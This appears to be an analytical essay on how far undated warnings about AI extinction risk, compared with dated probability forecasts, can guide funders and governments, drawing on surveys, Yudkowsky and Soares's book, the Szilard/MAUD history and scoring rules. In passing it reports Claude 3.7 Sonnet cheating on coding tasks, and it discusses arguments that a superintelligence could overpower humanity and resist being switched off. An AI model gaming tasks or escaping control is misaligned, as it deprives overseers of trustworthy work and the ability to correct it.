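# How much untimed claims about AI risk can guide decisions, compared with dated forecasts

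## Untimed claims, dated forecasts and what makes either useful

An untimed claim about AI risk is a statement that AI will or may lead to some harm, with no date and usually no probability. A dated forecast is a probability that a defined event will happen by a stated time. Public debate about AI mixes the two. Scientists sign warnings of human extinction that contain no year, and forecasters publish charts of how likely a given capability is by 2030, 2050 or 2100.

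Funders of AI safety work and governments both have to decide how to act on these claims. A funder, such as a foundation with a fixed sum to give away, must choose among research projects, training programmes and policy groups, and decide how fast to spend. A government must decide whether to pass laws on AI, which ones, and when. The funder risks its own money and can usually change course at the next round of grants, while the government moves more slowly and its laws bind people who may not believe the danger is real.

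According to decision theory, the study of rational choice, a claim is useful to either of them only if it could change a choice they make. Decision theorists call the expected improvement in the decision the value of information. If a funder would pay for the same laboratory whether dangerous AI is five years away or twenty-five, a perfect forecast of the year is worth nothing to that grant decision. A rough claim can be worth a great deal if it changes a large decision that was closely balanced.

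### From a bare warning to a full distribution

The best-known bare warning about AI is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023 in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence gives no date, no probability and no account of how extinction would happen, so people with very different expectations could sign it. A government can learn little from it beyond the fact that many of the people closest to the technology think the danger is real.

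Other warnings include a probability but no date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 were asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A separate group of 655 answered the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added, and gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that a 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance over all time. The undated figure should therefore be at least as high as the dated one, but the gap is surprisingly small. The researchers may have thought that nearly all the danger falls within a century, or the extra words may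 have made little impression on them. Even with the 100-year limit, a funder can't tell from the answers whether the risk peaks in ten years or in eighty.

Undated probabilities also vary a good deal depending on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* describes a survey that asked the audience of an event at Harvard nearly the same question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. This figure is not cleanly comparable with the researchers' 5%, because the audience had chosen to come, the wording differed slightly, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. The gap still suggests caution about treating any one such number as "the" risk.

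Adding a distant year makes the claim more definite. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median AI expert answered 3%, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, answered 0.38%. The 2100 deadline falls long after the decisions these forecasts might guide.

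An arrival distribution gives much more information because it spreads probabilities over the years in which something might happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes an example from a survey that the institute ran in April and May 2026. The survey covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that this would happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

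Those last three figures are conditional, which is easy to miss. Multiplying each by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with another 20% for the rest of the century and 20% for later or never. The products are approximate because each input is the median of a separate set of answers. The year of even odds therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, although a headline would give 2050.

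Another distribution from 2026 looks far more urgent. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update (2026)*, one author puts the chance at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, which the author considered too confident and lowered. The 60% by 2030 does not directly contradict the experts' 20% by 2039, because replacing the programmers at one company is a much smaller event than beating top professionals at every desk job, though the two groups probably do disagree. The AI Futures Project also assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

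Both distributions estimate when a capability will arrive, but not the chance that it does any harm once it exists. A funder who wants to use "AGI by 2050" as a reason to spend money has to add a claim about what AGI would do, and that claim is very often untimed.

Conditional claims leave out the date on purpose. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments under which a developer whose model shows some dangerous capability X must hold the model back until matching safeguards Y are working. In the worked example, X is the ability to talk a malicious novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The capability is a trigger, an observable event that people agree on in advance as the signal for a stated action. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who never expects one can both accept the commitment, since the sceptic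 expects it to require little more than regular testing. But a company still has to guess how many years it has before a model reaches the trigger, because safeguards take time to build.

### The date inside "soon"

Many warnings that people call untimed still imply a date. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long concerned with extinction risk, and define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They give no year for its arrival, but the word "premature" and their aim of preventing superintelligence "before we are ready" both concern timing. Elsewhere they write that another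 few years of recent progress might well take AI past human level at nearly everything, and that a halt might have to last decades. Together, these remarks amount to a rough forecast that superintelligence may arrive within years, while the world may not be ready for it for decades.

The claim that superintelligence will arrive "before we are ready" is about the order of two dates, the arrival of the technology and the completion of the safeguards. Someone can be confident about the order while being vague about both dates, provided that the two ranges hardly overlap. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that superintelligence will arrive in 5 to 20 years and the safeguards will take 30 to 60. Superintelligence then comes first, even though no one has named a year. But if superintelligence might take 80 years, the safeguards could be finished first, and anyone making the claim needs to give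 an argument about dates.

The same thing happens in the most prominent untimed argument of recent years, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its central claim, quoted in the national security publication Lawfare, is that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI would kill everyone on Earth. "Current" and "present" tie the claim to a period. If methods or understanding change enough, the claim no longer applies, and the chance of such a change depends on how long the field has. The date therefore affects whether the prediction is true, as well as how urgent it is. On the book's companion website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives no year and says the decisive advance may take another ten years or come tomorrow, but a few lines later it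 advises that humanity "should react soon".

One way to check whether advice depends on an unstated date is to replace "soon" with "in two hundred years" and see whether the advice still makes sense. It might still make sense to found a small academic field, but it would not make sense to halt large training runs this decade, so anyone who recommends a halt is relying on a forecast, even if they don't state it.

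The meaning of "soon" also changes over time. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses Helen Toner's observation about AI "timelines", or estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches some level of capability or effect. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, "short" timelines typically meant 10 to 20 years. Many people who now defend "long" timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. A funder may therefore think an old warning that timelines are short conflicts with a new one that they are long, when both predict the same wait.

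A forecast with a hidden date, such as "soon", also never reaches a day on which it can be shown to be wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the related argument that the theory behind Yudkowsky and Soares's book yields no testable predictions about the AI systems that come before superintelligence.

### Whether, what and when

A claim about AI can affect whether to act, what to do, and when to do it, and it may settle one of these questions without affecting the others. The rule about decision value is therefore easier to apply to each question separately.

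A probability without a date can be enough for a funder deciding whether to act. If a 5% chance of extinction persuades a foundation to open an AI programme, a better estimate of the year may add nothing to that decision, unless the danger is centuries away. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They object to using them for public policy, because a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and a number with no visible method behind it does not provide one. Grace's answer, in the AI Impacts document, is that governments cannot avoid guessing. Rushing or regulating a technology is already a large bet on how its benefits compare with its harms, and she would rather have the guesses of many informed people than the unacknowledged guess of whoever is in charge. Both points seem right,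 and they are compatible, because a government that cannot avoid a bet may still owe the public its reasons.

Which precautions make sense depends largely on how the harm would come about. The Carnegie Endowment example concerns expert advice on weapons, so the remedies are to stop users from tricking a model into giving that advice and to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Scher and colleagues fear a superintelligence that nobody can control, so they would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. A funder could choose between these two lines of work without a date. The one-sentence statement of 2023 doesn't help with that choice, because it gives neither a mechanism nor a year.

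Dates matter most for deciding when to act, because each measure has a lead time, the time between deciding on it and its taking effect. Ord, in his Forethought essay, puts the lead time of a book at about five years, from first plan to real influence. If the critical event comes in year T and a measure has a lead time of L years, the latest useful time to start is T − L. Whether the event is three or ten years away therefore matters a lot to someone planning a book, but whether it is thirty or forty years away hardly matters. Lead time also affects which measures to choose. A funder who expects the event soon will choose work that produces results within months over doctoral programmes and new institutions.

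How far to trust a dated forecast is a separate question that depends partly on the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about seven in ten occur. Checking calibration requires many forecasts whose dates have passed. A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of a new one, as a car insurer uses the accident records of similar drivers in the same city. For a technology without close precedents, the choice of reference class can determine the estimate.

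### Four views

Writers on AI risk disagree about which claims should guide action. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It site that it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive but easy to predict that it will be lethal, so humanity has to act without knowing the year. The Forecasting Research Institute assumes that a useful claim names an event, a time and a probability, so that others can compare it with rival claims and eventually score it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable for public policy, and that governments should prefer measures that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that the evidence cannot pin down a date, so funders and governments should plan for the whole range of credible dates, from next year to many decades away.

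## The view that the outcome can be foreseen when the date cannot

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend acting without a predicted date by distinguishing two kinds of prediction. Yudkowsky has also argued that no warning people agree on will come in time.

### Easy calls and hard calls

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into easy calls, which a person with the right knowledge can make reliably, and hard calls, which nobody can. In passages that Mowshowitz (2025) quotes in *Book Review*, they say it is a fairly easy call that someone will eventually build any technology the laws of physics allow, but a hard call which year that will happen. They class the question of what happens to everyone "if superintelligence gets built anytime soon" as an easy call.

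Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a mostly favourable review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists the results of searching the book for the phrase "easy call". They include the predictions that your next lottery ticket will lose, that the chess program Stockfish will beat you, and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. One easy call on the list was wrong. Anyone would have predicted in 1972 that Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed, but she survived, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a ray of hope.

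The list mixes two sorts of prediction. Lotteries and chess programs have long records, so anyone can count how often predictions about them come true. There is no record of superintelligences, so confidence in any prediction about them has to come entirely from the argument for it.

### Why an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path

The book's physical example is an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt, even though it is impossible to work out where each molecule will be in ten minutes. A vast number of molecular paths end in the same visible state, so the prediction doesn't depend on which one the molecules take. Melting a 20-gram cube takes about 6,700 joules of heat. 200 grams of water releases about 50,000 joules as it cools from 60°C to freezing point, more than seven times what the cube needs.

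By the same arithmetic, the prediction would fail if the ice weighed more than about 150 grams, because the water would reach freezing point before all the ice melted. It would also fail if someone put the glass in a freezer. So an outcome is easy to predict when nearly all paths lead to it, the forecaster knows the quantities that determine it, and nobody interferes.

For AI, the claim that nearly all paths lead to disaster has two parts, one about power and one about goals. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, illustrates the first with the chess program Stockfish. A person can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. In the same way, a smarter AI is more likely to achieve whatever goal it has. This seems right, but we can predict that Stockfish will win partly because we know that winning is its goal, and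 nobody knows what goal a superintelligence would have.

The lottery ticket fits the second part better. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI could end up with any of an enormous number of goals, and that people could survive under very few of them. They write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its developers train it. But a lottery ticket loses so reliably because the draw has nothing to do with its numbers. AI developers repeatedly adjust a model toward the behaviour they want, so the argument depends on how much those adjustments shape the model's goals.

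Barnett and colleagues think training shapes a model's goals a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected humans for reproducing but left them with a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could act only through the genome, whereas gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every one of a model's internal numbers directly. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child will very probably grow up to condemn it too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are, so its friendliness is weak evidence about its goals.

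The two sides also disagree about whether people could intervene to change the outcome. Engineers normally make a technology safe by releasing versions of it and fixing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail for superintelligence because every test has to happen before the AI is strong enough to kill everyone, and the solution has to work afterwards, on the first try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs, like Microsoft, can't easily be switched off but can't take over the world either. They expect these AIs to give people many chances to notice problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a comparison to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once they are grown, whether they grew quickly or slowly. The comparison holds only if nothing the keepers learn from young dragons helps with adult ones, which is the point in dispute.

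### From "could be dangerous" to "almost certainly fatal"

Barnett and colleagues accept that AI systems pose specific risks but object to the step from there to near-certain extinction. Endpoint reasoning supports the claims that superintelligence is possible, that someone will probably build it if nobody stops them, and that it could overpower humanity. To show that it would, Yudkowsky and Soares need their claims about goals and about the single try, and neither is supported by anything like the measurements behind the prediction about ice. Quirk, who wants superintelligence stopped, similarly objects that the physics comparison suggests a "natural law" level of confidence, and is less persuaded that an AI able to defeat humanity would choose to.

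A good theory of an endpoint also usually predicts something that people can check along the way. The heat calculation for the 20-gram cube implies that the water will settle at about 47°C, apart from heat lost to the room, and anyone who doubts this can use a thermometer to watch the water approach that temperature. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some interim evidence. They list cases such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and say that their theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating is a very human thing to do. Since both sides can explain the cheating after seeing it, it gives little reason to prefer one view over the other.

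The best reply to the objection is that a decision not to build superintelligence doesn't require near-certainty. Mowshowitz inserts "probably" before "dies" in the book's thesis and still concludes that building superintelligence would be highly unwise. Quirk dismisses the difference between probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The book says that readers who can't judge the argument can at least see that it is "not an easy call that everything is going to be fine".

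This is a good reply if the choice is between building superintelligence next year and not building it. But it replaces the easy call with a probability, which governments would then have to weigh against the disruption caused by stopping. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept less disruption to avoid it than someone who puts it at 95%.

### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that there will be no clear sign that the technology is close. If he is right, a government that cannot predict the date also cannot plan to wait for such a sign. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were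 alone reported it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time.

Yudkowsky thinks the students were mainly afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that would work like a fire alarm. After any impressive result, sceptics can say that the task was easier than it looked. They were largely right to say so in 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov using methods that were of little use for anything else.

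Yudkowsky didn't expect experts to raise the alarm either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky argued that when people can't yet see how to do something, it feels equally remote whether it is two years away or fifty. Two examples can't show how often experts make this mistake, but they do show that even people about to succeed may not know it.

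A reader commenting on the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Nothing about the die changes as the 1 approaches, so the expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 immediately before the 1 appears. The outcome is nevertheless close to certain, with a 64% chance of a 1 within 20 rolls and a 99.4% chance within 100.

Yudkowsky also warned that waiting becomes a habit. While raising money for the organisation that became MIRI, he found that people who planned to donate "next year" quite often had the same plan a year later. He proposed a test for anyone who thinks the date is too uncertain to act on. They imagine that everyone on Earth agreed that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within N years and that some policy was the right response. If they would then feel comfortable with the policy, their hesitation was about other people's opinions and had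 little to do with the date. The test is useful, but its result depends on N.

The essay makes a strong case that agreement won't arise by itself, but it is less convincing against an alarm that people set up beforehand. Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms because schools drilled them to, and that governments might train themselves to respond to a chosen AI milestone, even a somewhat arbitrary one. The if-then commitments that the Carnegie Endowment describes attempt this. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that nobody had convincingly proposed such a signal, and that the next person to try would name a different one. Mowshowitz doubts that signals would be enough, since people have already ignored several. He cites leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for decades despite clear warning signs because no one had definitive proof of harm.

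### What Szilard's warning obtained

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example of an undated warning is Leo Szilard's 1939 warning to the United States about nuclear weapons. On the If Anyone Builds It site, they write that Szilard could not have added that the first weapon would be ready to test in six years. The first test did take place six years later, in July 1945.

The *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (Einstein and Szilard, 1939), signed by Albert Einstein and dated 2 August 1939, told President Franklin Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction was almost certainly achievable "in the immediate future". It called bombs conceivable but "much less certain". It asked only for a trusted go-between, attention to the supply of uranium ore, and help in finding money for research.

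Roosevelt set up a committee, which first met in October. Szilard's memorandum that month, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939), estimated that a full chain-reaction experiment might need about 100 tonnes of graphite, and warned that nobody could yet forecast whether it would work. The committee recommended buying 4 tons of graphite for preliminary measurements and 50 tons of uranium oxide. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, officials reported the first transfer of money, $6,000, in February 1940, six months after the letter.

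In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls (1940), refugee physicists working in Britain, estimated in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that the critical size of a uranium bomb was about one pound, but said they lacked the experience to estimate its cost reliably. That spring the British government set up a group of scientists, code-named MAUD, to study the question. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in much more detail in July 1941.

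| | 1939 letter | 1941 MAUD report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Perhaps too heavy for an aircraft | 25 lb of uranium-235, in a firing mechanism of up to a ton |
| Effect | Might destroy a whole port | Equal to 1,800 tons of TNT |
| Cost | None given | About £5 million for a plant making three bombs a month |
| Date | None for a bomb | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 |

The committee also reasoned that Britain had to start planning a factory at once to have the weapon in two years, and that any considerable delay would push the date back by the same amount.

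Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the MAUD report's effect in Washington. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, had just received a disappointing report on uranium from the National Academy of Sciences. The MAUD report gave him specific plans from scientists he and Roosevelt trusted, and he immediately strengthened the uranium committee and ordered a new review. On 9 October 1941, Roosevelt approved a plan to build a bomb, according to a timeline in The Spokesman-Review. The new review, which the National Academy of Sciences (1941) delivered on 6 November, covered the chance of success, the destructive effect and the time needed.

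The MAUD figures were not very accurate. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 came about 19 months after the committee's date and exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT, about eight times the committee's estimate. The date was still useful because the decision depended on whether a bomb could be ready before the war ended, and the committee was right that it could.

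The date in the MAUD report doesn't fully explain its influence, since the report also contained new physics, a workable design and a cost estimate, and by 1941 the war had grown much larger. The Nuclear Museum calls the 1939 letter "vital" because it led to the first committee, and a history from OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, describes Roosevelt's approval of uranium research that October as the first of many decisions. Szilard was right that a bomb was possible, but the letter's central fear was mistaken, since the German programme never came close to building one.

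An undated warning was enough to get a committee and a little research money, but the decision to build a bomb followed a report with figures. The worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want is closer in scale to building the bomb. The comparison is imperfect because a halt doesn't require designing a bomb, but governments would still want to know what they were giving up and for how long.

### Whether a pause makes the date irrelevant

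Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argues that most changes in timelines make no difference to someone who already has a strong plan. On this view, a pause is robust because it makes sense under a wide range of dates, and a plan that every new forecast upsets is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. If a pause is the best choice at every credible date, a better forecast cannot improve the decision to support it.

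Elmore also thinks that attention to dates leads people to make bad choices. She has seen them abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse. They forget that a project can do good before it peaks, and that the danger may arrive later than the median forecast.

In the thread's most popular reply, tlevin agreed that people plan too much around a single median year but thought that narrower dates would be "incredibly useful". They would help people judge whether the current US administration will make the crucial decisions, whether a young researcher has time for graduate school, and how fast philanthropists should spend. They would also affect the value of technical safety research, since the most dangerous models are more likely to resemble today's if they arrive soon. Another commenter, calebp, argued that even a pause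 campaign has to decide how quickly to use its money and staff, and how to prepare for a "warning shot", an alarming incident that changes people's minds.

A third commenter raised the researcher Carl Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. Elmore replied that trying to time the campaign is too clever. She said people need time to get used to the idea, and she expects the movement to gain influence by using the influence it has. The date matters a great deal to a pause campaign if Shulman is right, and much less if Elmore is. Neither offered evidence from earlier campaigns, although another commenter cited research showing that US presidents' successes in Congress tend to lead to further successes.

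Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different decisions in mind. Elmore makes a good case that small changes in the forecast shouldn't affect whether someone supports a pause, while her critics are right that dates affect how to campaign for one and what else to fund. Elmore accepts that planning a career is one of the better reasons to think about timelines. Her argument also starts from a view about timing, since she says the risk has been "too high and too close" for at least two years.

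### Whether "act now" follows

One of the most persuasive examples in Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing today. But this example includes a date, and if the astronomers knew only that the aliens would land eventually, perhaps in a million years, it would be much less clear what anyone should do this year.

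The twenty-sided die has the same feature. Nobody knows when the 1 will appear, but the chance is known to be 5% on each roll, which gives the full probability distribution for when it first appears. A million-sided die will also show a 1 eventually, but preparing for it is not urgent because the chance on each roll is only one in a million.

If a one-year halt would prevent superintelligence from arriving that year, the extinction risk the halt removes is the chance that superintelligence would otherwise arrive that year multiplied by the chance that it would kill everyone.

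| | Chance of arrival this year | Chance it kills everyone | Risk from one more year without a halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believer, near date | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |
| Doubter, near date | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Believer, remote date | 0.01% | 95% | 0.0095% |

The doubter who expects superintelligence soon has about fifty times more reason to halt AI this year than the believer who expects it in the remote future. So even someone sure of the outcome needs some view of the date to decide whether to support a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that even the last figure amounts to more than 700,000 expected deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. That would justify a good deal of research, but it is a weaker case for a worldwide halt, which might also delay medicines and other life-saving benefits.

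Deciding to start work with a long lead time requires less information about dates. Another commenter on the fire-alarm essay expected that it would take more than fifty years to solve the problem of giving AI the right values, and concluded that serious work should begin now even if superhuman AI were certain to be a hundred years away. This reasoning is reasonable for research, which is cheap and may fail several times before it succeeds, but not for a halt to AI development.

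Yudkowsky and Soares also don't need to name a year. On the If Anyone Builds It site they say that if action requires knowing the day of the week on which superintelligence will come, "we're out of luck". A case for acting now needs a much looser claim that can be defended, such as that the chance of arrival is at least 1% in each of the next ten years. They hint at such a claim when they point out how often forecasters have had to move their dates earlier. They would still have to defend it as a forecast, even though it would leave open whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or 2060.

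## The view that a claim needs a date and a probability

Philip Tetlock, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, wants public forecasters to make claims much like "at least a 1% chance in each of the next ten years". He identified the first superforecasters in his research on forecasting tournaments, and later founded the Forecasting Research Institute with Josh Rosenberg, its chief executive, and others. They argue that vague words let a speaker claim success whatever happens, whereas anyone can score a dated probability. The scores show whose judgement deserves trust, and a clearer idea of when AI will have large effects helps funders decide where to put money and people.

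### What vague words allow

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that famous pundits appear to take risks without taking any. They describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can check their accuracy afterwards. He thought this was rational, because surprises are common and do not disprove a vague prediction. Such pundits gain little by giving numbers. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Tetlock told a conference in June 2026 that "the best they can do is tie" and that they lose status if they are wrong.

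The word "could" gives the most protection against being proved wrong. Someone who says that AI could soon escape human control can take credit if it does, and if it hasn't after ten years, they can point out that they only said "could". People can also have better reasons to be vague. A percentage in the one-sentence 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, for example, might have suggested more knowledge than its signatories had. But officials who receive such a statement still have to guess at the numbers, and their guesses may differ widely.

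### How people read "likely"

Tetlock (2016), in *How Much Better Can We Get*, listed the probabilities that some common phrases can mean. "Could happen" ranged from 2% to 56%, and "a real possibility" from 22% to 89%. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, an adviser wrote that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked workshop participants what probability those words meant, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*.

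In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether numbers help people interpret words such as "likely". They gave 924 people eight sentences from American intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Intelligence agencies define these terms officially, with "likely" meaning 55% to 80%. Participants wrote down the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the report's writer intended, and the researchers measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. Someone who answered 1% to 15% for "very unlikely", which officially means 5% to 20%, would score 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together.

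People who saw only the words averaged an overlap of 32%. With the official range in brackets after the word, the average rose to 66%. People who were given a link to a table of definitions instead averaged only 39%, partly because fewer than half of them clicked on it.

The participants' best estimates varied more for "unlikely" (a standard deviation of 21 percentage points) than for "likely" (13 points). This complicates warnings about AI, because many researchers who take extinction seriously also think it unlikely.

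Professionals can disagree just as widely. Ebert, Miller and colleagues surveyed 19 of Scotland's 24 professional avalanche forecasters for *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025). They asked how many slopes in 100 would avalanche if "triggering is likely", a phrase from the scale these forecasters use. The answers ran from 8 to 64, and ten of the 19 were 50 or lower. One explanation the researchers offer is that people use "likely" for lower probabilities when an event is rare and severe. If so, the word is especially hard to interpret in a warning about catastrophe.

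Stating forecasts as numbers exposes errors, though it doesn't make the forecaster right. The avalanche forecasters estimated, on average, that a person crossing a large steep slope would set off an avalanche on about 42 slopes in 100 when the danger level was "considerable", the middle of five levels. Ebert and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of no more than about 1%. That figure is rough, but a gap this large would have been hard to notice while everyone was using only words.

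### Scoring a forecast

The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Suppose a forecaster gives probability *p* to an event with a deadline. Let *o* be 1 if the event happens by then and 0 if it doesn't. In its original form, the score adds the squared errors for the two possible outcomes:

(*p* − *o*)² + ((1 − *p*) − (1 − *o*))² = 2(*p* − *o*)²

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a particular engineering exam by 31 December 2027 scores 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 if one passes by then, and 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 if none does.

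| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score if the true chance is 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% gets the best expected score by saying 80%, and a worse one by exaggerating to 100% or retreating to 50%.

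Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, explains in its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting that such proper scoring rules reward informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella, and averages a score of 0.42. Another forecaster says "90%" on a quarter of the days and "10%" on the rest, and it rains exactly that often in each group. The second forecaster is equally well calibrated but averages 0.18.

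Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored tournaments that scored forecasts of world events. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a score of 0.32 was roughly the middle of the field, while the best superforecasters scored about 0.13. Someone could achieve that by being 93% confident and right 93% of the time. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which would be very unlikely if they had only been lucky. Tetlock (2015) adds in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits* that the winners outperformed intelligence analysts with access to classified information. This is good evidence that scores can identify people worth listening to about world events, but it doesn't show whether their skill carries over to AI.

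### Why an untimed claim has no score

The formula needs a value for *o*. If someone says there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction but gives no date, *o* never becomes 0, because the event could still happen later. If they say 20% by the end of 2035, and humanity is still here on 1 January 2036, *o* is 0 and the score is 0.08.

A date isn't enough if the event is vague. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Without a definition of "reliable", nobody can say whether it came true.

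Vague probabilities cause a similar problem. Tetlock proposed asking panels of readers to translate pundits' phrases into numbers, and inviting the pundits to correct those numbers. When the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers wrote that the risks "tilt heavily" toward inflation below official targets, the panel took this to mean between 70% and 99%, and settled on 85%. Superforecasters gave the same outcome a 72% probability. If inflation did stay below target, Summers's score would depend mostly on how the panel read his phrase, ranging from 0.18 at 70% to 0.0002 at 99%.

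A forecast with a distant deadline can be scored eventually, but nobody can use the outcome in 2100 to decide whose extinction forecast to trust this year. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also asks about nearer events and has studied which of them would be most informative about the distant ones.

Untimed claims can still be true and useful. The prediction that ice will melt in hot water is reliable because of the physics, whatever the forecaster's record. A score is evidence about the forecaster, and it matters most when listeners can't judge the argument for themselves. Governments are often in that position with AI, because well-informed people give them confident arguments for opposite conclusions.

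### Whether forecasts have changed decisions

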